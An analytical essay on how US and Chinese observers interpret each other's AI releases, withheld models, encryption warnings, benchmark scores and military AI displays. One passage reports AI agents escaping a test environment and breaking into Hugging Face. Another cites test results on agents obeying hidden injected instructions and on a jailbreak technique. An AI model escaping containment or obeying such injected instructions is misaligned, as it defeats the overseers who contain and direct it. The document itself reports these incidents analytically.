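The case that Beijing did not time R1's release for Trump's inauguration is stronger. DeepSeek had previewed the model in November and released its base model in December. Chinese companies like to release their work before the Lunar New Year, which fell on 29 January. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released its own reasoning model on the same day as R1, and hardly anyone abroad treated that as a message to Trump. Li's invitation to Liang shows that officials had noticed him, but not that they chose the release date. To spoil the inauguration, the release would also have had to attract attention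 that day, but the alarm came a week later.

On 27 January the American chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry. Much of the shock came from comparing a reported training cost of under $6 million with the billions that American companies were spending.

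The figure came from DeepSeek's paper on the December model, which stated that the figure covered only the final training run and left out earlier research and experiments. It also excluded the price of buying the chips. This correction was therefore available before the panic began, but it was only partial, since a cheap final run still showed that DeepSeek was using its chips very efficiently.

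### Models that companies held back

A company can also influence observers by delaying a release. CSET's *Decoding Intentions* compares how OpenAI and Anthropic released their language models. OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4 in March 2023, describing the model's risks and what the company had done about them. CSET thought the card worked poorly as a signal of commitment to safety, because OpenAI had released ChatGPT a few months earlier and set off a rush among its competitors. Anthropic had held back its own chatbot, Claude, until other companies had similar products on the market. CSET treated the delay as a costly signal of restraint, because Anthropic gave up a chance to release early.

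One weakness of the example as a guide for governments is that companies also delay products that aren't ready, and outsiders could not have told at the time whether that was the reason here. Helen Toner, who helped write the report, also sat on OpenAI's board, so she knew more about one of the companies than a foreign analyst would. CSET warns that officials may misinterpret signals if they lack the context to assess a capability.

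In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview was too powerful to release to the general public (Forrest 2026, *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released*). Forrest calls this a first, although OpenAI had held back the full version of a much weaker model, GPT-2, for most of 2019. In the United States, the announcement looked like a warning, and perhaps like responsible behaviour.

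Beijing seems to have seen Anthropic's Mythos as a threat. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reported in August that China was promoting open AI to the world while privately fearing a closed American model that it could not use. *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) described a rare official article from September in which Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as risks to Chinese infrastructure. The article appeared under Chen's name in a magazine that China's internet regulator publishes, according to *Kina rustar för att AI ska slita sig* (Colliander, 2026).

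Chen's reading is plausible. A company would decline to sell a dangerous model to foreigners whether it was being cautious or reserving the model for its own government. Chinese observers would find the announcement about equally likely in either case, so it can do little to reassure them. It also confirms that the model is powerful. But if Anthropic had announced nothing, it could not have warned the people whose software the model might attack.

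Chen also had his own reasons to raise the concern, since a security minister gains authority from foreign threats. His signed article in an official magazine was a public argument and may differ from what his analysts tell him. Still, the concern was consistent with other official statements. ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026) describes Chinese authorities as wary of closed American models in general.

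Appeals for restraint have met a similar response. On 14 September 2026 China's foreign ministry objected to a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for Washington to curb China's AI, according to Associated Press' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026). Amodei made the call as part of a wider argument for slowing AI everywhere, but a listener in Beijing could fairly conclude that the slowdown would fall mainly on China, whatever he intended.

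Foreign observers also can't be sure that a company itself decided to withhold a model. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the Trump administration has rejected or pulled back several. When an expected American model doesn't appear, the cause may therefore be a company's caution, an ordinary delay or a government order. Chinese analysts who assume that Washington is behind American companies' decisions will sometimes be right.

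### The encryption warnings of December 2026

Incidents reveal things that nobody planned to show. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site 虎嗅, treated the break-in as an accident and as one reason the US and Chinese governments needed a way to call each other.

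The warnings about encryption that followed in December are harder to classify. They began with a rumour on 26 November, when a developer, Franz Bruckhoff, wrote on X that he had heard an AI laboratory had broken RSA-2048, a standard that protects websites, banking and email. More than 2.3 million people saw the post, according to 智东西's *虚惊一场？* ("A false alarm?", 2026).

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography that an unreleased Claude model had largely produced. Lattice cryptography is the mathematics behind new standards that should withstand attacks by quantum computers. One paper described an attack that would need a quantum computer far beyond any that exists. 虎嗅's *人类最强加密防线被破解？* (2026) estimated that using the attack against one version of the new American standard would take more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations.

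Chinese outlets interpreted the papers in opposite ways on the same day. 新智元's *官宣！Anthropic论文震动密码学界，人类最强加密防线被破解* (2026) said in its headline that humanity's strongest encryption had been broken, but the article told readers their bank accounts were safe. 智东西 pointed out that current encryption was intact. In the United States, Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, also told readers not to worry. By 1 December the rumour looked like a false alarm.

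The next day the NSA issued an urgent warning that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", and that these discoveries, together with quantum computing, posed a "significant threat". In a second statement the same day, the NSA and two other American bodies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". 凤凰网's *多家AI企业取得密码学新发现，美国国家安全局警告：构成“重大威胁* (2026) reported to Chinese readers that Reuters could not reconcile the two statements.

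The headline of Tangermann (2026), *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, went further than anything the NSA had announced. The price of bitcoin fell. Segal objected in *What the NSA’s Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means* that the official text was mostly a call for a dull upgrade that people had been postponing for years.

Some cryptographers read the joint statement more closely. The lattice attack concerned future quantum computers, so they inferred that the words "currently in use" referred to at least one unpublished finding, as 凤凰网's *尽快、加速”，深夜紧急联合声明，硅谷巨头罕见同时拉响警报* (2026) reported. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the finding was new and valid and involved other algorithms, according to 凤凰网's *美政府、科技巨头为何紧急呼吁升级加密？* (2026), which relayed a Financial Times story. Two people who knew about the disclosures told the newspaper that RSA-2048 was not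 broken.

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

The rumour was wrong about RSA-2048 but right that a laboratory was keeping something back. People who dismissed it after reading the lattice papers correctly rejected the RSA-2048 claim, but assumed that this settled the other claim too. The two events were easy to treat as one because they came two days apart and involved the same company.

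The warning was deliberate and aimed at anyone running vulnerable systems. It also revealed to every foreign intelligence service that the weaknesses exist and that AI can find them, which is useful even without the method. Choosing whether to conceal or reveal a capability is harder in this case because defenders can't act on a secret. VandeHei reports that officials had asked the laboratories to pause this work, partly because they feared China might steal it. He also reports that the companies believed they could plausibly break encryption with enough computing power but had not done so.

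A Chinese analyst might draw a darker conclusion from the NSA's early knowledge of the progress. The agency, whose job includes reading other countries' communications, had been in private talks with the laboratories since the summer and knew months before the public did. 王 (2026), in the China Science Daily article *Anthropic发布量子破译算法，密钥还安全吗？*, reported researchers' suggestion that AI companies might hold unpublished results or share them only with American agencies. 虎嗅, analysing the lattice papers, argued that unreleased models had become strategic assets and that the laboratories now had the means to attack as well as defend.

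The public warning is some evidence against that suspicion, because an agency that wanted to exploit the weaknesses for as long as possible would have kept quiet. But the NSA may have expected others to find the same weaknesses soon, in which case it lost little by issuing the warning. How the Chinese government interpreted the episode is unknown. The state news agency Xinhua reported the warning and the existence of two statements (杨 (2026), in *美政府呼吁升级加密系统以防AI破解*), and the interpretations above come from journalists and commentators.

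### How outsiders test a rival's model

A model is easiest to test when its developer publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces. DeepSeek published R1's weights, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later tested R1 and two newer DeepSeek models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) compared the three with four American models on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems.

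The best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks. One American model also cost 35 per cent less to use for similar results. This complicates DeepSeek's reputation for being cheap, though the comparison doesn't cover the cost of training.

Other tests measured security. AI agents carry out tasks such as reading and sending email, and an attacker can hide instructions in the material they read. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on the American models. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

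These results are good evidence of how the models compared in September 2025, because DeepSeek's best model in the test, V3.1, was about as new as OpenAI's GPT-5. They cannot show that the January alarm over R1 was mistaken, because R1 was eight months old by September. According to Business Today (2026), Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that R1 had briefly matched the best American system in February 2025.

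CAISI also had an interest in the result. A White House plan had ordered the tests, and the announcement quoted the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that "American AI dominates". Because the weights are public, a sceptic in Beijing could rerun the published benchmarks, but not the private ones that CAISI had built with universities and other agencies.

Closed models run on their owner's computers, so outsiders can test them only while the owner allows access. Anthropic does not offer its coding tool, Claude Code, in China, but Chinese developers use it widely. *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks* (Chow, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Beijing warned of security risks in older versions, and that Anthropic replied that users in China had never had permission to use the tool. By then the US and Chinese governments had each reported a security problem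 in the other country's popular AI. Either finding could be both accurate and convenient for the government that published it.

The owner of a closed model can also suddenly replace the version behind its name or slow the model down for certain customers. Chinese testers learn little about what a model can do when it refuses a request, since the company's own staff may be able to get the answer.

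Outsiders have to infer what an unreleased model can do from the work it produces. The lattice papers ran to 541 pages and came with proofs that a computer can check, so cryptographers could confirm the mathematics without using the model. But they could not tell from the proofs how many attempts the model needed or how much the people working with it helped.

An observer who knew nothing about the mathematics could also have guessed that the finding was real from how companies responded. Anthropic and OpenAI are moving their systems to the new encryption standards by the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. That is expensive and disruptive, and they would have little reason to hurry if they saw no threat. Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and others signed a statement supporting the move after the government or the laboratories had briefed them.

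People can also prove that they knew a secret without revealing it. In mid-November Charles Hoskinson, who founded the cryptocurrency Cardano, posted a hash of the main lattice paper's title. A hash is a string of characters that is computed from a text and can't be turned back into it. Once the paper appeared, the hash would prove that he had known the title beforehand. But titles can be guessed, and according to 虎嗅, Michael DeBono used two AI models to try likely wordings until one produced the same hash, which leaked the title before Anthropic published the paper.

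### Why scores mislead

A benchmark score is supposed to measure how well a model solves problems it hasn't seen. But benchmarks circulate on the internet, and companies train models on internet text, so a model may have been trained on the questions and answers even if nobody cheated. An evaluator can avoid this problem by keeping the questions secret, as CAISI did with some of its tests, but other people then have to trust the results.

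Companies can also choose which version of a model to submit to a public ranking. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 model in a ranking where users vote for the better of two answers. Meta had tuned that version for conversation and released a different one for download. A foreign analyst who relied on the ranking would have assessed a model that almost nobody could use.

Copying also makes a rival's AI releases harder to interpret. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, which is much cheaper than working out how to produce such answers from scratch. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this within days of R1's success. According to 虎嗅's commentary on the US-China talks, on 8 September 2026 three American security agencies made the same accusation against six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu). China's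 foreign ministry replied that the country's AI was the product of self-reliance and told Washington to stop making groundless accusations.

Outsiders can't judge this dispute well. The best evidence would be records of which accounts asked an American model millions of questions, but those records are held by American companies, which gain if Washington restricts their competitors. The ministry's denial doesn't help outsiders judge the dispute either.

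Even if the accusation of distillation is true, a distilled model that can find flaws in software is just as dangerous to the software's owner as an original one. But its score exaggerates how well its developer could do alone, and a company that depends on copying will find it hard to overtake the company it copies. An observer forecasting who will lead in three years therefore has to take distillation into account, while one worried about an attack next month can ignore it.

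Scores also don't show how much computing power a model used. Many models do better when they work longer on each question or make many attempts and keep the best. OpenAI's o3 set a record on a well-known set of puzzles in December 2024 by spending what may have been thousands of dollars on each one. A score reported without its cost therefore doesn't show whether the owner could repeat the result ten thousand times in a week. The laboratories' belief that they could perhaps break encryption with enough computing power is an extreme example. To judge how close the danger was, a foreign government would have to know both the model's ability and the number of spare chips.

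### How far apart the two countries are

Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models range from almost nothing to more than a year. Stanford's index reported in 2026 that the gap had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model ahead by 2.7 per cent in March. The Chinese outlet Caixin Global (2026) reported the same figure. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, found that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average since 2023. Kyle Chan, who testified to a US House committee in April 2026, put the lag at several months or more.

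| Source | What it compares | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford's index, in Business Today | Users' votes between two models' answers, March 2026 | American lead of 2.7% |
| Epoch AI | Scores on a combined index since 2023 | Chinese models 7 months behind on average, and between 4 and 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and best closed models on that index since January 2026 | Open-weight models 4 months, or 8 points, behind |
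| NIST | Share of software and hacking tasks solved, September 2025 | Best American model over 20% ahead of DeepSeek's best |
| Chan | Expert judgement, April 2026 | Several months or more |

The 2.7 per cent gap is the least informative number in the table because it depends on where the rating scale starts. The scale works like the one used for chess players. Anthropic's model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model, from ByteDance, had 1,464, which means that users would prefer the American model's answer about 55 per cent of the time. If the organisers added 1,000 points to every model's score, that 55 per cent would stay the same, but the gap would shrink to 1.6 per cent.

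Users' votes also measure something different from difficult tests. Two models may write equally pleasant answers to everyday questions while only one can find a flaw in an operating system. This probably explains why Stanford found that the two countries had "traded the lead multiple times since early 2025", while on Epoch's index every leading model since 2023 has been American. A defence ministry should care more about the difficult tests.

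scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes two ways to measure how far a follower trails the leader in time. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader had the ability the follower has now, which anyone can look up. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level, which requires a forecast about chips, talent and how much AI speeds up research. A government planning its defences wants the forward-looking gap but usually gets the backward-looking one.

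Companies also release models weeks or months apart, so the measured gap fluctuates even if both countries' laboratories are improving steadily. It looks smallest just after a Chinese release and largest just after an American one. A measurement taken in the month after R1 would have been unusually small. Epoch's range of 4 to 14 months probably reflects some of this fluctuation as well as real changes in the gap.

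Popularity is a poor substitute for any of these measures. On OpenRouter, a service through which developers use many companies' models, Chinese models handle about three times as much text each week as American ones, which the 虎嗅 commentary cites as evidence of parity. But developers choose models partly on price, and the service covers only part of the market. The same commentary notes that American models still held the top six places in a ranking based on users' votes.

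All the published estimates compare released models, and the most capable American ones may be unreleased. The models that found the encryption weaknesses were not for sale, so no ranking could have included them. Chinese companies may be holding models back too. Washington can examine American models before release but sees mostly the published Chinese ones, so it is likely to overestimate its lead. Beijing presumably sees mostly the released American models and could underestimate how far behind it is, unless it assumes the worst about the models it cannot see, as Chen's article on Mythos suggests it might.

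## Observed military trials, parades and combat use

Foreign analysts can download a published language model and test it for as long as they like, but they rarely get to test a rival's military drone. They see it in a parade, at an exhibition, in a bystander's phone video or in another country's war. In nearly all of these settings, they can see the aircraft, boat or vehicle but not the software that is supposed to make it autonomous.

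### Parades and air shows

On 3 September 2025 China held a parade in Beijing to mark 80 years since the end of the Second World War. Crewless ground vehicles, underwater and aerial drones, and autonomous aircraft designed to fly alongside piloted jets got more attention than the tanks and marching troops, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. The drones went past on trucks, so spectators could judge their size and shape and conclude that China had built at least one of each, or a good mock-up, but could not tell whether any could keep formation with a jet or choose a target.

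*Combat drones to star at Zhuhai show* (Zhao, 2026) describes Airshow China, held every two years in the southern city of Zhuhai, as the only regular event where the public can closely observe Chinese military hardware, particularly export models. The latest show opened on 7 December 2026 with more than 460 items in its weapons hall, over 30 per cent of them new or upgraded, according to China Military Online's *Digital and Intelligent Military Equipment Takes Spotlight at Airshow China 2026* (2026).

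Xinhua's *China's flagship airshow opens with advanced military equipment making public debuts* (2026) reported that two stealth fighters, the J-20A and J-35A, and a large transport aircraft flew on the first day, all of them crewed. It also reported that the air force had "demonstrated" several drones, including the new GJ-12, but did not make clear whether they flew. Citing information at the exhibition, it said the GJ-12's jobs include attacking air defences and helping other aircraft win control of the air. The evidence of autonomy at the show was therefore mostly the exhibition's own description.

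A commentary in Global Times' *Airshow China* (2026) described the show's theme as a move from single weapons to whole systems that work together. Its evidence included the placement of the navy's booth next to the state shipbuilder's. A display in an exhibition hall can't show whether a drone, a ship and a command post can exchange data under attack, which is probably the most important question about the PLA's use of AI.

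The show has several audiences. Defense News' *The PLA super-sizes its weapons displays it at China's biennial air show* (2026) described an effort to impress the Chinese public and foreign governments, with an eye on exports. CNA's *China showcases stealth fighters, drones at biggest air show* (2026) reported that American officers were there to watch. The J-35A served at least two of these audiences. The air force flew one, while another on the ground had its manufacturer's badge on the tail fins instead of the air force's. Observers quoted in Sun's *China's J-35A stealth fighter arrives in Zhuhai for first-ever static display* (2026) thought the badge could mean that the company was offering the aircraft for export. Analysts had drawn the opposite kind of conclusion from the military paint on the J-20 in 2011.

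Observers can infer almost nothing about intent from the date of an air show, because the organisers hold it every two years regardless of diplomatic events. The choice of exhibits is more informative, but commercial motives distort it. A company selling drones has reason to exaggerate what they can do, and may also keep its best version for its own country's forces.

### Aircraft and swarms that appear online

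The two tailless Chinese prototypes that surfaced on 26 December 2024 were in some ways better evidence than anything at Zhuhai. Bystanders filmed them in flight from several angles, which is hard to fake, and the footage came without an exhibitor's claims. The videos established that the aircraft could fly, and their shape suggested that the designers wanted stealth and long range. The videos did not show how much of the flying a computer did, or whether the aircraft would one day direct drones. Some observers pointed out that 26 December is Mao Zedong's birthday, but this is only weak evidence of a deliberate signal, since many dates in the Chinese calendar fall near some anniversary.

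The United States had pictures of the Chinese aircraft but no official explanation, whereas it revealed its own new fighter through official statements. An Air Force official said in September 2020 that a full-size demonstrator had already flown, and President Trump announced the resulting aircraft, the F-47, in March 2025 with an artist's picture. Beijing had no photograph of the American aircraft in flight.

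A drone swarm is harder to judge from a video than a new fighter jet. In October 2016 three American fighter jets released 103 small drones over California, and the Pentagon published a video three months later. Officials said the drones made decisions collectively and adjusted their formation without a leader. The video shows a crowd of drones moving together, but drone light shows look much the same and are often more impressive. Chinese companies have flown shows with more than ten thousand drones at a time, each following a precomputed path.

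An observer would learn more by watching how a swarm responds to jamming or losses, which publicity videos seldom show. Intelligence agencies may be able to listen for radio traffic between a swarm and its operators, and silence would suggest that the drones were flying themselves. But the war in Ukraine has made silence ambiguous, because pilots there steer many drones through fibre-optic cables, without any radio signal.

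### The dogfights of the X-62A

The US Air Force's X-62A is an F-16 fighter modified so that a computer can fly it. In September 2023, AI programs flew it in mock dogfights against an ordinary piloted F-16. The Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced this in April 2024. They said that the safety pilots aboard the X-62A had not needed to take over during the dogfights, but they did not say which aircraft won.

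The dogfights were a routine test that the programme needed anyway, but announcing them was a signal of some kind. Congress was a likely audience as well as Beijing, since the Air Force was asking it to pay for a fleet of uncrewed combat aircraft. That same month, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall told senators he would fly in the X-62A himself, and he did so in May.

In the announcement, the Air Force said that its engineers had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. For a foreign analyst, this was probably more useful than the video, since an F-16 flown by AI looks like any other F-16. If the claim is true, the engineers could revise and fly such software quickly, which is a better guide to the next few years than one dogfight. But Beijing had no evidence for the claim beyond the Air Force's statement.

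The United States has had the same difficulty. In March 2023 the South China Morning Post reported that Chinese researchers had flown a small AI-controlled drone against one steered by a person on the ground, and that the AI won in about 90 seconds. The report was based on the researchers' own paper. The person on the ground had a much poorer view than a pilot in a cockpit would have, so the result is weak evidence that the AI could beat such a pilot.

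### Combat as a demonstration

Combat use is harder to stage than a trial or parade, because the enemy is trying to make the weapon fail. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) list AI-enabled systems from several countries and separate those that militaries have only demonstrated from those they have deployed. They warn that AI weapons may do much worse in combat than in exercises, since a model can fail abruptly in conditions that its training did not cover. For example, a targeting system trained in forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert.

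Combat also leaves wreckage to examine. Ukrainian specialists who took apart Russian Lancet drones, which crash into their targets, found a small Nvidia computer of the kind that can run image recognition. This fits reports that the Lancet can find targets by itself, but it doesn't prove that the drone chose its target. In many such weapons a person picks the target and the software only keeps the drone on course for the last few hundred metres. Published footage doesn't help much, because Russian channels rarely post misses.

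The best-known claim of an autonomous attack is still unresolved. In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that forces in Libya had used the Turkish Kargu-2 drone against retreating fighters in 2020. The panel described the drone as a weapon programmed to attack without a data link to its operator. The manufacturer replied that the drone can't attack until an operator presses a button. Both statements could be true if the drone has an autonomous mode that nobody used that day. A witness on the ground could not have told whether the drone was in that mode.

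Software that helps officers choose targets is even harder to observe because it runs in an office and leaves no wreckage. Outsiders learned about Lavender, an Israeli system, in April 2024, when the magazine +972 published interviews with intelligence officers who said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The Israeli military said it had no system that identified terrorists and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. Israel did not intend this disclosure, and the dispute is about how much officers relied on the machine, which only insiders could know.

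Rivals study these wars closely even when they are not the intended audience. Breaking Defense's *What China's PLA says it is learning from the Iran war* (2026) describes PLA-linked articles that recommend pairing advanced air defences with cheaper sensors and interceptors and spreading out the most important parts of the network. These lessons about what works don't show what Chinese analysts concluded about American intentions towards China.

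Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, judge that smaller wars are likely to speed up military competition in AI by showing what works and spreading that knowledge. They judge only the direction of this effect, not its size. Simmons-Edler and colleagues add that uncertainty has a similar effect, because officials who don't know how good a rival's weapons are may overestimate them to avoid spending too little. A clear demonstration in Ukraine could therefore reduce exaggerated fears of a rival's weapons, as well as create justified ones.

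| Setting | What outsiders saw working | What they saw only on display | What they could not check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing parade, 2025 | Trucks and piloted aircraft | Aerial and underwater drones | Whether the drones worked |
| Zhuhai air show, 2026 | Piloted fighters, transports and helicopters | Many of the uncrewed systems | Autonomy and data-sharing |
| Tailless aircraft, 2024 | Two prototypes in flight | Nothing | Sensors, software, control of drones |
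| Swarm videos | Many drones moving together | Nothing | Whether a person or a fixed script steered them |
| X-62A, 2023 | Edited footage of dogfights | Nothing | The results, and how often the AI failed |
| Ukraine and the Middle East | Hits, wreckage, damage | Nothing | Who or what chose the target |

### Checking a display against other records

Because analysts can't see the software, they look for evidence that wasn't meant to impress foreigners. Purchasing records are the most useful kind. The Record's *China's PLA has made extraordinary progress in procuring AI for combat*, which describes an earlier study of 343 PLA contracts, points out that armed forces can't afford everything, so what they buy indicates what they want.

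In the largest public study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) used keyword searches and language models to find 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024, and checked a sample by hand. The contracts went to 1,560 organisations, of which 338 won two or more. Among these 338, the large state-owned arms companies ranked highest, but nearly three-quarters were firms that reported no state ownership, most of them founded after 2010.

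The PLA published 1,039 notices between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of about 20 per cent. The 2,090 notices that gave a price totalled $535.5 million, or about $250,000 each, a tiny share of Chinese military spending. McFaul and colleagues had no access to classified contracts, so the true total is almost certainly much higher.

A companion study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), examined more than 9,000 PLA requests for proposals from the same two years. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments and prototypes. The PLA wanted software to find American ships and submarines, fuse data from many sensors and help commanders choose targets.

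The PLA purchase requests reviewed included none for major weapons. Most were for software and components, whereas the parade consisted of large machines, so the records provide limited evidence for or against the capabilities it displayed. At best, they show that the PLA was also paying for some of what those machines would need.

In 2023 or 2024, at least one part of the PLA requested a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances greater than 200 miles. The request is a reason to doubt that any earlier swarm video showed a finished product, though the buyer may only have wanted a better or cheaper version of one it already had.

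Procurement notices come close to what Jervis called an index, evidence that is hard to fake, because the PLA wrote them for Chinese contractors, who would waste their time on false ones. But they are becoming weaker evidence as foreigners come to rely on them. Probasco and colleagues studied notices that are no longer online and left out references to individual documents because of their sensitivity, so other researchers can't easily check the work. A military that knows foreigners read its notices could also plant false ones.

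Other records help with other questions:

- Repeated imagery can show that a programme is continuing. In October 2025 photographs appeared of a second example of the larger tailless aircraft, with different exhaust nozzles and landing gear. Designers don't usually rework a prop.
- Exercise reports can show whether ordinary units use a weapon. Asia Society's *PLA Watch 14* (2026) found it most notable that drone warfare had become part of the PLA's annual training requirements, where it had previously featured in one-off exercises.
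- Patents show that somebody worked on a method, and when. They are cheap to file and often describe things that nobody builds, so they are weak evidence of a working weapon.
- Doctrine shows what a military says it intends. The PLA's official newspaper has long maintained that AI can't replace commanders, but Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, calls this a promise that the PLA may no longer be able to keep.

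The same issue of *PLA Watch* describes an incident for which a routine explanation and an alarming one could both be true. Early in 2026 a Chinese reconnaissance drone briefly entered the airspace of Pratas, an island that Taiwan controls, and Taiwan's forces warned it by radio. The PLA said it had conducted "completely legitimate and lawful" routine training in the area. If drone flights are now part of annual training, the flight may well have been routine for the unit, even though someone had to choose its route.

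Chinese military writing also gives reasons to doubt the displays. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 articles published in 16 PLA-linked journals between January 2024 and July 2025. Most were about using AI to speed up the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to hitting it. Contributors complained of too little data, inadequate algorithms and officers who understood AI poorly. These complaints are believable because they embarrass the PLA, but researchers everywhere also stress shortcomings when they want funding.

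Beijing can check American claims more easily. The Pentagon's budget requests, congressional hearings and government audits are mostly public, and they regularly contradict its press releases. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap drones within two years. At the deadline, American news outlets reported that the number was in the hundreds.

### How Chinese military writers read American programmes

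Chinese interpretations of American military AI are best documented for Replicator and a related idea, "Hellscape". Hellscape is the name American commanders in the Pacific use for a plan to fill the Taiwan Strait with drones if China invades. *Crossing a Hellscape* (Easton, 2026), a US Naval War College paper, compares what Chinese officials said about Replicator and Hellscape with what specialists wrote.

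A Chinese defence ministry spokesman said that Americans who advocated Hellscape should prepare "to burn in hell", and the PLA's main media outlet called the United States a paper tiger. But many specialists took the idea seriously. They agreed that large numbers of cheap drones might be the future of war, and suggested countermeasures such as laser weapons on ships, better electronic warfare and attacks on American supply lines.

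Some also thought that Hellscape was partly a ploy to weaken China's will to use force over Taiwan and make it spend money on defences. Mahnken suspects almost the same motive behind Chinese and Russian disclosures. The suspicion about Hellscape may be right, since American officials talked about it in public and presumably wanted Beijing to listen, but the plan could still be real.

Easton concludes that the Chinese authorities probably find the ideas worrying but are not convinced that the Americans have made them work. The claim that they are unconvinced is well supported, because Chinese specialists could follow Replicator's delays in the American press. The claim that they are worried rests partly on how angry the officials sounded. Officials might sound just as angry about a plan they thought was hopeless, so the specialists' proposals are better evidence of worry.

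American and Chinese analysts each tend to think that the other country is ahead or catching up. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* reviewed 59 Chinese-language articles from 2020 to 2022 by PLA officers, defence engineers and academics. Many of the writers feared that the PLA was behind the US military, though they also saw AI as a chance to overtake it. Sam Bresnick, the report's author, said on a Lawfare podcast that Americans worry China is catching up, while the Chinese worry that they are still behind and that the gap may be widening. An American display of strength may therefore alarm Chinese analysts more than it surprises them.

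Those authors also worried about miscalculation. *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* (Bresnick, 2024) reports that many thought AI could cause conflicts to escalate quickly and beyond anyone's control, perhaps even to nuclear war. Wang and colleagues, however, found that the PLA journals of 2024 and 2025 paid little attention to escalation, which they call a possible blind spot.

The two reviews may not conflict. The earlier one included civilian academics, while the later one used journals linked to the PLA, whose authors were mostly asking how to make weapons work. The worry may also have faded, or editors may have begun to discourage it, and neither review can rule this out. Comparing the same journals across both periods would help distinguish these explanations. Until someone does, American officials shouldn't assume that PLA planners share the concerns of the Chinese academics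 they meet at conferences.

Software may soon do some of the interpreting. Several of the requests Probasco and colleagues collected were for systems to gather news, social media and business data and predict political tensions and other events. The researchers warn that this could complicate signalling. If an American admiral staged a test for Chinese officers to see, they might learn of it only through a program's summary of the press coverage. If the program counted articles, it could also report one widely covered test as a pattern of tests.

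### Whether governments time their tests

Observers often infer a message from a test's date, so it matters whether governments choose dates to send one. The most thorough research is about North Korea, which tests missiles frequently and denounces the annual exercises of American and South Korean forces.

On the morning of 2 March 2015, North Korea fired two short-range missiles a few hours before two U.S.-ROK military exercises began. The timing was "hardly coincidence", according to CSIS's *Exactly How Provocative are U.S.-ROK Military Exercises?*. Researchers have tested this view by comparing North Korea's behaviour around exercises with its behaviour at other times, and have reached different conclusions.

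In *War Games*, D'Orazio (2012) counted North Korea's hostile statements and acts towards South Korea and the United States in every week from 1998 to 2010, using software that extracted who did what to whom, and when, from 6.5 million news documents. With negative binomial regression, a statistical method for counts that vary a lot, he found that hostility generally did not rise around joint US-South Korean military exercises. North Korea was hostile so often that the exercise weeks barely stood out. D'Orazio suspects that those weeks seem worse because journalists pay more attention then. The one partial exception was that some kinds of hostility rose around the most intense exercises, according to The National Interest's *How North Korea Perceives—and Responds—to U.S.-South Korea Joint Military Exercises*.

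*DPRK provocations and US-ROK Military Exercises* (Cha, Lee and Lim, 2016) lists friendly and hostile exchanges between North Korea and the United States before, during and after the spring and autumn exercises of each year from 2005 to 2016. It found that the exercises made no difference to North Korea's behaviour. North Korea stayed restrained if relations had been good beforehand and was more likely to be belligerent if they had been bad. This study is weaker than D'Orazio's because the researchers decided for themselves which exchanges counted as friendly, and because there was no year without exercises for comparison.

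In *Joint Military Exercises and Crisis Dynamics on the Korean Peninsula*, Bernhardt and Sukin (2021) reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that exercises provoke North Korean threats and actions, including missile tests, and that North Korea sees the exercises as a serious danger.

| Study | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| D'Orazio | Weekly counts of hostile words and acts, 1998–2010 | No general rise around exercises |
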